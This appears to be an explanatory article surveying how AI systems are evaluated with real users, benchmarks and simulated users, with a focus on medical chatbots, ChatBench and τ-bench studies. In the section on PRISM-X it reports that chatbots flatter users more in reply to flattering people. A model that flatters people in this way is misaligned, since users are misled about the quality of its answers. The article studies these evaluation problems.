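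METR does not trust these numbers and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial was therefore missing the people and tasks for which users expected the greatest benefit, and nobody can tell from the remaining data how accurate those expectations were.

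METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers early that year about their own gains from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value. They knew about the earlier misjudgment, so they may have been more realistic than other respondents or may have overcorrected. Seven respondents answered ten times or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. A large gain is quite plausible with the tools of 2026, but self-reports can't establish its size.

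### When clinicians and patients prefer the same design

Users' ratings sometimes do follow the quality of the system. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) at Google tested chatbots that help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. They randomly assigned participants to a control chatbot with minimal instructions or to an agent, built on the same model, that led them through a fixed series of steps. The steps included questions about their health, an explanation of what to expect and a list of topics to raise. The analysis covered 866 conversations with 802 US adults, most of whom used the structured agent.

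Three doctors, who did not know the design of the study, reviewed 272 of the completed conversations. They rated every step as comprehensive in 67% of conversations with the structured agent and 51% of those with the control chatbot. Users' ratings also favored the structured agent. Users felt prepared for their visit after 74% of conversations with it, compared with 57% for the control chatbot, and satisfaction was 74% compared with 62%.

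Yet when Tan and colleagues compared doctors' and users' ratings of the same conversations, they found no significant correlation. They conclude that satisfaction can't stand in for clinical quality. This result is compatible with the agreement about the designs. By the rule for two questionnaire items with one factor in common, a shared preference for one design produces a correlation equal to the product of each rating's correlation with the design. The percentages above imply that each of those correlations is only about 0.15, because opinions varied widely within both groups. Their product is about 0.02, which is too small for a study of this size to detect. Average ratings from hundreds of users can therefore identify the better of two designs even if one user's rating is almost useless for judging the quality of that user's conversation.

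The lack of a significant correlation is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Tan and colleagues tested whether any correlation was stronger than 0.30, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. The doctors also gave most conversations high marks, and when marks vary so little, a correlation with users' ratings is harder to detect.

It probably helped that users could see much of what made the structured agent better, such as a list of sensible questions to ask their doctor. But the two systems did not differ significantly in safety. Doctors gave favourable safety ratings to 94% of conversations with the structured agent and 96% of those with the control chatbot. So the study did not test whether users would have noticed if the more helpful design had been the more dangerous one. The experiment with the wrong drug dose suggests that many would not.

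### When users can see what they are rating

Jones and colleagues tested how much it matters whether users can see how good the advice is. In their first two experiments, students discussed five reasoning questions with an assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never. The 123 students in one experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 students in the other did not. At the end, students rated on a seven-point scale how likely they would be to follow the assistant's advice in a real situation.

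Students who had learned the correct answers rated the assistant that had always been right 4.1 and the one that had always been wrong 2.5. Without this feedback, the ratings were 4.5 and 3.9, and the difference was not statistically significant. Behaviour followed the same pattern in the fifth conversation, where the assistant argued against every student's first answer. With feedback, the assistant that had been right persuaded 95% of students and the one that had been wrong persuaded 61%. Without feedback, they persuaded 90% and 89%. The experiments with and without feedback took place at different times, but a third experiment, which assigned feedback at random, confirmed the pattern.

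Students' ratings were imprecise even when they saw the correct answers. They gave 3.9 to the assistant that had been right half of the time, hardly less than to the one that had always been right. They also could not tell why an assistant was wrong. Someone had instructed the assistant that was always wrong to mislead them, but they thought it about as likely that it had made honest mistakes.

People can sometimes recognise quality without feedback if they know the subject. The first conversation was about a question that students had answered with great confidence. Assistants that disagreed with them succeeded 84% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 57% when they argued for the wrong one. This advantage disappeared in the fifth conversation of the first two experiments, which was about a question students were very unsure of. But people mostly ask chatbots about things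 they don't know, so they have little to check the answers against.

Ratings are therefore most informative about qualities that users can observe. Users can tell whether a chatbot is slow, its explanations are clear and its code runs, but they usually can't tell whether a diagnosis is correct, whether a contract has a gap that will matter in three years or whether a friend would describe a quarrel differently. An average satisfaction of 4.4 out of 5 can be good evidence about the qualities users can observe and almost none about the others. Users also have trouble judging how they would have done without the system, as the developers in METR's study found.

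Users can judge more of a system's qualities if developers ask for ratings later, when users know how things turned out. Tan and colleagues contacted people 14 days after they had used the chatbot. They received 95 responses, but only 59 came from people who had seen a doctor since then, including 13 from the control group. Of these, about 78% of users of the structured agent and 69% of the control group said that the visit had matched the expectations they had discussed with the chatbot, but with so few people this difference could easily be due to chance.

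## Do benchmark scores predict how people fare with an AI?

Most users can't tell whether a diagnosis is correct, but researchers can compare it with an answer key. In a benchmark, they give a model a fixed set of tasks and score its answers, usually without a human user. Before releasing a medical chatbot, developers often test it on questions from licensing exams. A high score means the model usually answers correctly when it receives a complete, well-written question. But a person with a headache has to write the question, understand the answer and decide what to do. Several studies have now scored models alone and people using the same models on the same problems, so researchers can check how well the first score predicts the second.

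### A medical trial with 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether large language models (LLMs) help people decide what to do about their symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The three all agreed on the best thing to do in each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

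The trial ran between August and October 2024 with 1,298 UK adults. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios, chose one of the five steps and named the conditions they had considered. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted, most often the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses.

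When the models received the full text of the scenarios, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the LLM users. If about a third of the LLM users succeeded, a little under half of the control group did.

The drop from 94.9% to 34.5% probably exaggerates the loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so longer answers had a better chance. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and the models may well have named more. The drop was smaller for the course of action, at about 12 percentage points rather than 60. Even with complete information, the models alone chose the right step in only 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in at most 44.2%, which was not significantly different from the control group.

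The comparison with the control group matters most because it shows how access to an LLM affected people. Those with access did not choose care measurably better than the control group, and they were worse at naming conditions. Yet people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend LLMs to friends or family for medical purposes.

### What users left out and what they kept

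Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to find where the correct conditions were lost. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. On average, the drop was about 26 percentage points by the time the model had given its suggestions, and it grew by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the user's final answer.

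The first loss was partly due to missing information. In a random sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with gallstones, for example, did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether their symptoms could be related to stress, which limited how useful the model's answer could be. The models also made mistakes. One gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case, and another recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

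GPT-4o told one person with the student's headache to lie down in a dark room and another to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues give this as an extreme example of inconsistency, since the two people's messages were very similar. But only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. The first had described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which the model should have treated as alarming anyway. The first person left out the sudden onset, and the model failed to ask about it.

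The second loss occurred because users were poor at choosing among the model's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so picking at random from the model's suggestions would have worked almost as well.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether a benchmark could have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions as the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Conversations with simulated patients did not predict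 the human results well either.

The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than these gaps, because some of the benchmark scores were based on very few questions, including only six about tinnitus and ten about bleeding around the brain. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its score on six questions has a standard error of about 16 points, which is large enough to hide a moderate relationship.

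### The same questions with and without a user

*ChatBench* (2025) uses more questions and avoids this problem. Chang, Anderson and Hofman took 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. They collected answers from two models alone (GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b), from people alone, and from people who could talk to one of the models. The dataset contains 7,336 conversations. Some participants answered each question themselves before they saw the chatbot, while others went directly to it. In the main study, participants earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer.

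Without users, GPT-4o was on average 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama-3.1-8b. The gap shrank to 9 points when people went directly to the chatbot and 5 points when they answered on their own first. A company choosing between an expensive model and a cheap one might decide differently depending on which of these numbers it saw.

Benchmark scores also poorly predicted which questions people would get right with AI. The correlation between a model's accuracy and its users' accuracy on each question was about 0.45. Measurement error can't explain a correlation this low, because Chang and colleagues calculated that it would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if users' answers had come from the same distribution as the model's. Using people's accuracy without AI as a second predictor raised the correlation only to between 0.55 and 0.63. The model's accuracy was even worse at predicting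 how much users improved on a question, with a correlation of about 0.26.

### Why strong and weak models look more alike with users

Users get some questions wrong that the model would have answered correctly on its own, usually because they ask it an incomplete question. They also get some questions right that the model would have got wrong.

Only 34% of conversations followed the pattern that a benchmark assumes, in which the user enters the question almost word for word, the model answers and the user accepts the answer. For one question in the study, users had to identify which of four numbers does not round to 500 when rounded to the nearest hundred. A user who types only "what rounds to 500?" may get a correct explanation of the rule but still has to apply it to the four options.

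Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which users answered a question wrongly even though GPT-4o alone had answered it correctly in all 50 attempts. In 36% of these conversations, the model gave the user the right answer but the user didn't use it. The model gave a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. So most of these errors arose because users asked the model a different question from the one in the benchmark.

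They also looked at the reverse case, questions that a model alone got right less than 10% of the time but a user working with it got right. In nearly half of these conversations, the model gave the right answer, presumably because of how the user had asked. In the rest, users reached the answer themselves. This was especially common with Llama-3.1-8b, which made more mistakes for users to catch.

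A simple calculation shows why both effects narrow the gap between models. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy alone, $k$ the share of questions it would get right that users also get right with it, and $c$ the share of questions it would get wrong that users get right anyway. The accuracy of users with the model is then

$$u = a k + (1 - a)\, c$$

and if $k$ and $c$ are the same for both models, the gap between them is

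$$u_1 - u_2 = (a_1 - a_2)(k - c)$$

Suppose that one model is right 85% of the time and another 60%, that $k$ is 0.80 and that $c$ is 0.45. Users would be right about 75% of the time with the first model and 66% with the second, so the gap would shrink from 25 points to 9. It shrinks because the better model gives users more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. Benchmark scores would carry over fully only if users never lost a right answer and never corrected a wrong one.

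People using a model can do better or worse than its benchmark score. Users of GPT-4o did worse than the model alone on 57% of questions and better on 15%. Users of Llama-3.1-8b did worse on 39% and better on 44%.

People's ability to correct a model probably depends on being able to talk to it. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed ChatBench answers from 667 people and found that people improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone. In another dataset, 1,621 people received fixed advice with an explanation and could not reply. On every question where the advice was wrong, people with AI did worse than people without it.

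### How much of the gap comes from the test

Public leaderboards often require the model to answer benchmark questions with a single letter, which makes scoring easy but prevents the model from working through a calculation. Chang and colleagues also tried a free-text format, in which they gave the model only the question and the options, and a second model extracted its answer. The letter-only scores differed from real users' accuracy by 21 percentage points on average and the free-text scores by 10, so the letter-only format accounted for about half of the apparent gap.

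The choice of baseline can even reverse a conclusion. Riedl and Weidmann report that people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, which they put at 71%. Chang and colleagues found that, on mathematics questions, people with GPT-4o did significantly worse than the model alone answering in free text. Both papers used ChatBench data, but they seem to have scored or averaged the models' answers differently, since the gap between GPT-4o alone and Llama-3.1-8b alone is 32 points in Riedl and Weidmann's figures and 25 points in Chang and colleagues' free-text figures. The gains over people working alone, 24 points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama-3.1-8b, do not depend on which baseline is used for the model alone.

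In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Compared with the better of the two, the combination tended to do worse on tasks that involved making decisions. It tended to do better where people alone outperformed the AI, which suggests that those people were also better at judging when to follow it. The mathematics results for GPT-4o fit this pattern well. The Oxford result is worse than the pattern, because LLM users named fewer relevant conditions than people without an LLM, although those people could use the internet.

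### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, February 2026) tested how well ChatGPT Health judges how urgently someone needs care. OpenAI had launched this version of its chatbot for health questions a month earlier. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 case descriptions and submitted each in 16 variants, which differed in details such as the patient's race or whether a friend had played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) through C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) to D (go to the emergency department now). In 51.6% of emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed, an error called under-triage.

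That figure represents 33 errors in 64 responses to only four case descriptions. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. One description of each condition included measurements such as blood tests, and the other did not. The chatbot under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses (88%) and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32 (16%). In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis, it made no such errors in 128 responses. If Ramaswamy and colleagues had pooled these responses with the original 64, the headline figure would have been 17%.

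Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) also questioned the format. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, they first tested five models on an asthma case of their own. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a lettered answer, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Two Gemini models showed the same pattern, while two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

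This suggested that forced choice was causing failures that would not occur in a normal chat, and an early version of the paper argued that natural conversation improves the models' performance. The latest version withdraws that general claim. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models the original 60 cases, the models did worse on the emergencies in natural conversation than under forced choice.

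| Case description | Form of answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | letter, with the original rules | 81.8% | 17% |
| original | free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| rewritten in a patient's words | free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| rewritten in a patient's words | letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

The free-text answers did worse partly because two language models, acting as judges, had to convert them into letters. Typical advice for the ketoacidosis case without measurements was to check blood sugar and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the values were high or the patient couldn't check them. The judges usually scored this as C. The scale has no letter for "today" or for advice that depends on a measurement the patient hasn't taken yet. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage was scored as C.

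Fraile Navarro and colleagues show convincingly that 51.6% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails people in emergencies, but they don't show that it is safe. They tested other models, and because each format produced new answers, they can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. The models also did badly on the asthma case without measurements in all four formats. Either the models make the same mistake or the answer key is too strict, and the doctor who audited the answers leaned towards the second explanation. The patient could still speak in full sentences, and doctors can reasonably disagree about whether such a patient needs to go to the emergency department.

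Ramaswamy and colleagues expect the chatbot to do no better with real users, who give less complete information than a written case. The Oxford trial supports this. But a chatbot in ordinary use can ask for missing information, which the instructions in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study prohibited. In the replication, 37% of the free-text answers included at least one question for the patient, which nobody was there to answer.

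### Has the gap narrowed?

Companies have since replaced the models in the Oxford trial and ChatBench with much better ones. The four models in *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) scored between 92% and 99% on MedQA. Scores this close to the maximum can hardly distinguish good models from each other, let alone predict which will serve patients better. It is unclear whether members of the public also do better with the newer models, because the large user studies from 2026 mostly used older ones. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on benchmarks but were unsure whether users would benefit.

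There is some evidence that users leave out details a chatbot needs. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google study in which 13,917 people described real symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user before settling on a diagnosis. The researchers counted a chatbot as accurate if its five most likely diagnoses included the one a healthcare provider had given the participant. The four interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the version led by the user. All five ran on the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the improvement came from how the chatbot conducted the conversation. A benchmark that supplies all the symptoms at the start could not have detected this improvement.

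Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list but not what people concluded from it. In the Oxford trial, at least half of the loss occurred when people interpreted the chatbot's answers. Some participants in the Breda study may also have known their diagnosis before the conversation, which would have made it easier to describe the right symptoms.

Newer models do not reliably conduct such interviews on their own. For *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues wrote four scripts in which a patient begins with a vague message and reveals the danger later. One patient writes that they are throwing up and that it may be food poisoning, and only later mentions having diabetes and skipping their insulin. In 9 of 12 conversations in July 2026, current models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave advice on home care before the patient had answered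 any questions. A short instruction to ask about urgent matters first stopped this in every conversation, but only one of the three models then asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication in its first reply. Four scripts are too few to establish how common the problem is, but models with excellent exam results can still skip the questions on which a diagnosis depends.

Users with medical training may benefit more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students were randomly assigned to work with or without an LLM. Those with an LLM ranked the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students know which symptoms matter and can recognise a plausible diagnosis, so they are less likely to leave out key details or overlook a correct suggestion. But better diagnoses in test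 cases do not necessarily lead to better health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial of 9,691 patients in Kenya. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had an LLM and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment, the estimate favoured the LLM, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### What benchmarks do better

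Benchmarks are still needed. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2026), Adam Mahdi, one of the leaders of the Oxford trial, said that standardised tests alone are not enough, and compared tests with real users to clinical trials of new medicines. Benchmarks have a role similar to the laboratory tests that researchers run on a medicine before they give it to anyone.

The clearest advantage of benchmarks is that they can cover more cases than user studies. The Oxford trial needed 2,400 responses from people to cover ten scenarios. Chang and colleagues collected 50 answers per model to each of 396 questions in each of three formats. Ramaswamy and colleagues could change one detail of a case, such as the patient's race, and keep everything else the same. A user study with 60 cases in 16 variants would need 960 responses from people to cover each combination once.

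Benchmarks are also easier to repeat. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could rerun the ChatGPT Health cases on six other models, remove one instruction at a time and find out which parts of the result depended on the format. People remember cases they have seen, so researchers can't give the same participants the same case four times. User studies are also slow. The Oxford trial finished collecting data in October 2024 and appeared in a journal sixteen months later, whereas a developer can rerun a benchmark the day a new model is ready.

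Finally, researchers can test dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk. It would be unethical to ask suicidal people to try a chatbot that might respond badly, but *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested psychiatric emergencies without any patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues found a fault in ChatGPT Health this way. When a fictional 27-year-old said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, it displayed a crisis helpline in all 16 variants, but in none when the same message also included normal laboratory results. An ordinary user study would almost certainly have missed this, because it would have needed suicidal participants who also mentioned their laboratory results.

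Existing benchmarks test less than they could. According to *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), only 73 of roughly 18,700 items in health benchmarks concern suicidal thoughts, and 69 of those consist of a single message. But a person in a crisis may take several messages to say what is wrong, and a model that responds well to a clear first message may miss hints in a longer conversation.

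## Can simulated users replace people in tests?

Benchmarks with longer conversations need someone to play the user. Researchers often use a second language model, known as a simulated user. Its prompt contains a goal, the facts a person in that situation would know and sometimes a persona. In one task from τ-bench, a widely used benchmark for customer-service agents, the model plays a shopper who wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no suitable keyboard is available, the shopper wants to exchange only the thermostat. The original prompt also describes the shopper as detail-oriented. Software passes messages between the simulated shopper and the agent until the conversation ends, then checks whether the shop's database contains the right orders.

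Developers use simulated users because they are cheap, fast and repeatable, like ordinary benchmarks. In the Oxford medical trial, Bean and colleagues took almost eight weeks to collect data from people and paid each participant £2.25. A developer can run thousands of simulated conversations overnight. Researchers have to give people and simulators the same tasks to find out whether simulated results also hold for people.

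### Simulated patients who all chose alike

Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with GPT-4o playing the patient. They told it in the prompt that it had no medical knowledge, must not invent symptoms and should use plain language. GPT-4o consulted the same three models as the human participants, ten times per model for each of the ten scenarios.

The simulated patients chose the right course of action in 57.3% of conversations, compared with at most 44.2% for people, and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, compared with less than 34.5%. The simulation reproduced some of the loss of accuracy between a model and its user, but in naming conditions the loss was only a little over half as large as with people.

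Inflated scores would matter less if they still showed which scenarios people find hard. To check this, Bean and colleagues fitted a line that predicted people's accuracy on each scenario from the simulated patients' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on a scenario, people also scored 10 points higher on average. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action, and between −0.17 and −0.01 for conditions. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but none of their confidence intervals extends above 0.62.

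The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Running such a simulation ten times gives a developer little more information than running it once.

### Success depends on the simulator and the speaker

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench and changed only the model that simulated the shopper. The agent's success rate on 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. If two companies tested the same agent with different simulators, one could easily conclude that its product was better than the other's.

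They then recruited people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete some of these tasks with the same agent. They chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs, so the average simulated success rate was 50% by design. With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, which is fairly close, but the errors were larger at individual levels. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where every simulated run had failed, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where 60% of simulated runs had succeeded.

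The first of these errors could partly be chance. If an agent succeeds on a task 20% of the time, it will fail five runs in a row about one time in three, so some tasks probably looked harder than they were. Chance doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because the agent averaged more than 60% over all the retail tasks.

How well simulated users matched real people also depended on how those people spoke. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The simulated average of 50% was close to the rate for the first group but about 11 points too high for AAVE speakers. Seshadri and colleagues also averaged the gap between simulated and human success over the six levels of difficulty. Among people aged 18 to 34, this average gap was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American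 English and 18.9 points for both AAVE speakers and Indian participants, the two worst matches.

Changing the prompt narrowed the gap for only some groups. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to use fewer polite phrases, the gap narrowed for AAVE speakers but widened for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated shopper a typical local name and a home city narrowed the gap for India but widened it for Kenya.

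### Why agents have an easier time with simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose models playing the customer, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

One reason is that simulated users give more information at once. In one task, the agent asked a customer for a name and zip code, and a person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered in full sentences and later confirmed the item, order number and refund method in a single message. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight. Overall, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In web search, *AutoSim* (2026) also found that simulated users wrote longer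 messages, with 37.5 words per message compared with 12.8 for real users.

Simulated users are also more cooperative. When the agent retrieved the wrong flight reservation, a person rejected it bluntly and repeated the words "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised, wrote that it wasn't sure which reservation was right and asked for help. Real customers sometimes accused the agent of being useless or demanded that it waive a fee, while simulators more often suggested another approach. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones using 2,790 real sales conversations with known outcomes. After a sales pitch, simulated customers went on deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real ones. A company that tests a pushy sales agent on such simulated customers will underestimate how many people the agent drives away.

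Finally, simulators give more generous ratings than people do. Zhou and colleagues had people and GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points higher for human-likeness, on a scale of only three points, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point question about using it again. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. A developer who replaces users' ratings with simulated ones therefore adds a new bias to a measure that often doesn't match quality anyway.

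Asking simulated users to behave more realistically does not easily remove these differences. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, but it also expressed too much uncertainty, and its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) points out that checking whether individual conversations look realistic can miss patterns across many conversations. For example, one patient, well-organised customer is believable, but a call centre's customers would not normally all be like that.

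### Finding faults and comparing systems

Simulated users are most useful when they don't need to be typical. If a medical chatbot tells a simulated patient with a fever and a stiff neck to wait until morning, the developer has found a fault, even without knowing how many real patients would trigger it. Simulators seem to be better at exposing the system's own mistakes than at exposing misunderstandings. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with people, and they blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people.

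Simulators can also help developers compare systems. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models and ranked them. GPT-4o then played each participant, based on that person's profile, and did the same. The simulated users put the models in the same overall order as people did, and the two sets of overall scores correlated at 0.98. But a simulated participant picked the same favourite as the real one only 32.3% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on their favourite 68.8% of the time.

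The overall ranking can be right because many individual errors cancel out. For example, simulated users chose the model that came first in their prompt 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2% of the time. Kirk and colleagues had shuffled the order, so this bias didn't favour any model. Still, a correlation of 0.98 is less impressive with only four models. In another version of the test, GPT-4o read the real conversations and ranked the models, but swapped the top two. Simulated rankings are therefore better evidence about large differences between models than about small ones.

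Simulated users are also poor evidence about sycophancy. In the same study, they flattered the models much more than people did. When a person became more flattering, the model tended to flatter more in its next reply, but when a simulated user did, it tended to flatter less. A simulation could therefore miss conversations in which a person and a chatbot increasingly flatter each other.

Comparisons between groups of simulated users can also show effects that people would not. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of language models on 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) examines one possible reason, which is that the model may simulate a different sort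 of person in each condition. The two groups would then differ in more than the version of the product they use.

Checking whether several simulators agree is only a partial safeguard, because simulators that agree may well be making the same mistake. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) used six language models to predict survey answers in 12 countries and found that 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all six.

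### Training a simulator on real conversations

Chang and colleagues used their ChatBench conversations to train a better simulator. They gave GPT-4o a multiple-choice question and had it write a first message to the chatbot. After each reply, it either chose an answer or wrote another message. Before this training, the simulator rarely reproduced human mistakes and greatly overestimated how often people would be right. They then trained it on people's messages and answers for 60% of the questions and tested it on the rest.

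Training raised the correlation between simulated and human accuracy on the new questions from 0.41 to 0.63 for conversations with GPT-4o, and from 0.39 to 0.65 for conversations with Llama-3.1-8b. But the untrained simulator had done worse than an ordinary benchmark, in which the chatbot is asked each question directly. The benchmark gave correlations of 0.49 and 0.61, so the trained simulator was clearly more useful for GPT-4o but hardly more useful for Llama-3.1-8b. Chang and colleagues tested the simulator on the same subjects and chatbots that it was trained on, so it might do worse with a new chatbot.

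Other results suggest that training can do more than prompting. *AutoSim* brought simulated search users closer to real ones by changing the model's weights, after several kinds of prompt had failed. *TRACER* (2026) trained a customer-service simulator that reveals information more gradually, as real customers do. But the kind of training matters. Zhou and colleagues tested four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or behave like humans, and none closed the gap between simulated and real users. Agents succeeded less often with these models than with people, probably because the models were bad at following the task instructions.

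### Correcting many simulated runs with a few human ones

Hullman and colleagues argue that past agreement between simulators and people can't rule out systematic errors in a new study. For firm conclusions, they recommend collecting some human data each time and using it to correct the simulation. Suppose a developer has $N$ simulated runs with an average result of $\bar f_N$, and people complete $n$ tasks that a simulator also completes. If $y_i$ is the human result on task $i$ and $f_i$ the simulated one, the corrected estimate is

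$$\hat\theta = \bar f_N + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)$$

Prediction-powered inference corrects the result from simulated users by the difference between people and simulated users on a set of paired tasks. If simulated users succeed in 80% of 10,000 runs, but on 300 paired tasks they succeed 80% of the time and people succeed 68% of the time, the corrected estimate is 80 + (68 − 80) = 68%.

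In this example the developer could have used the human average directly, since it is also 68%. The simulation changes the estimate if the 300 tasks are unusually hard or easy. If simulated users had succeeded on only 76% of them, the tasks would probably have been harder than average, and the corrected estimate would be 80 + (68 − 76) = 72%.

This adjustment improves precision only if simulated users and people tend to succeed on the same tasks. The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

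$$\frac{\text{Var}(y-f)}{n} + \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N}$$

The second term is tiny with 10,000 runs, so nearly everything depends on how much the difference between human and simulated results varies from task to task. Here are two ways in which the 300 paired tasks could turn out, both with success rates of 68% for people and 80% for simulated users:

| Result on the paired task | Results move together | Results are unrelated |
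|---|---|---|
| both succeed | 200 | 163 |
| only the simulated user succeeds | 40 | 77 |
| only the person succeeds | 4 | 41 |
| both fail | 56 | 19 |
| 95% margin of error, corrected estimate | ±4.2 points | ±7.0 points |

The 300 human results alone would have a margin of ±5.3 points. The simulation therefore improves the estimate when human and simulated results are correlated, but makes it worse when they are unrelated, because the correction adds the simulator's noise to the human noise. *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025) explains that the correction helps when $\text{Var}(y-f)$ is smaller than $\text{Var}(y)$, where $y$ is the human result and $f$ the simulated one. With these success rates, that requires a correlation above about 0.43 between the two on the same task. The simulated patients in the Oxford trial would probably have fallen below that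 threshold, because their success in naming conditions had no visible relationship to people's.

*PPI++* (2023) reduces the risk by giving the simulated data a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how useful they are. At a weight of 0, the estimate is simply the human average. With the best weight and very many simulated runs, $n$ human results are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

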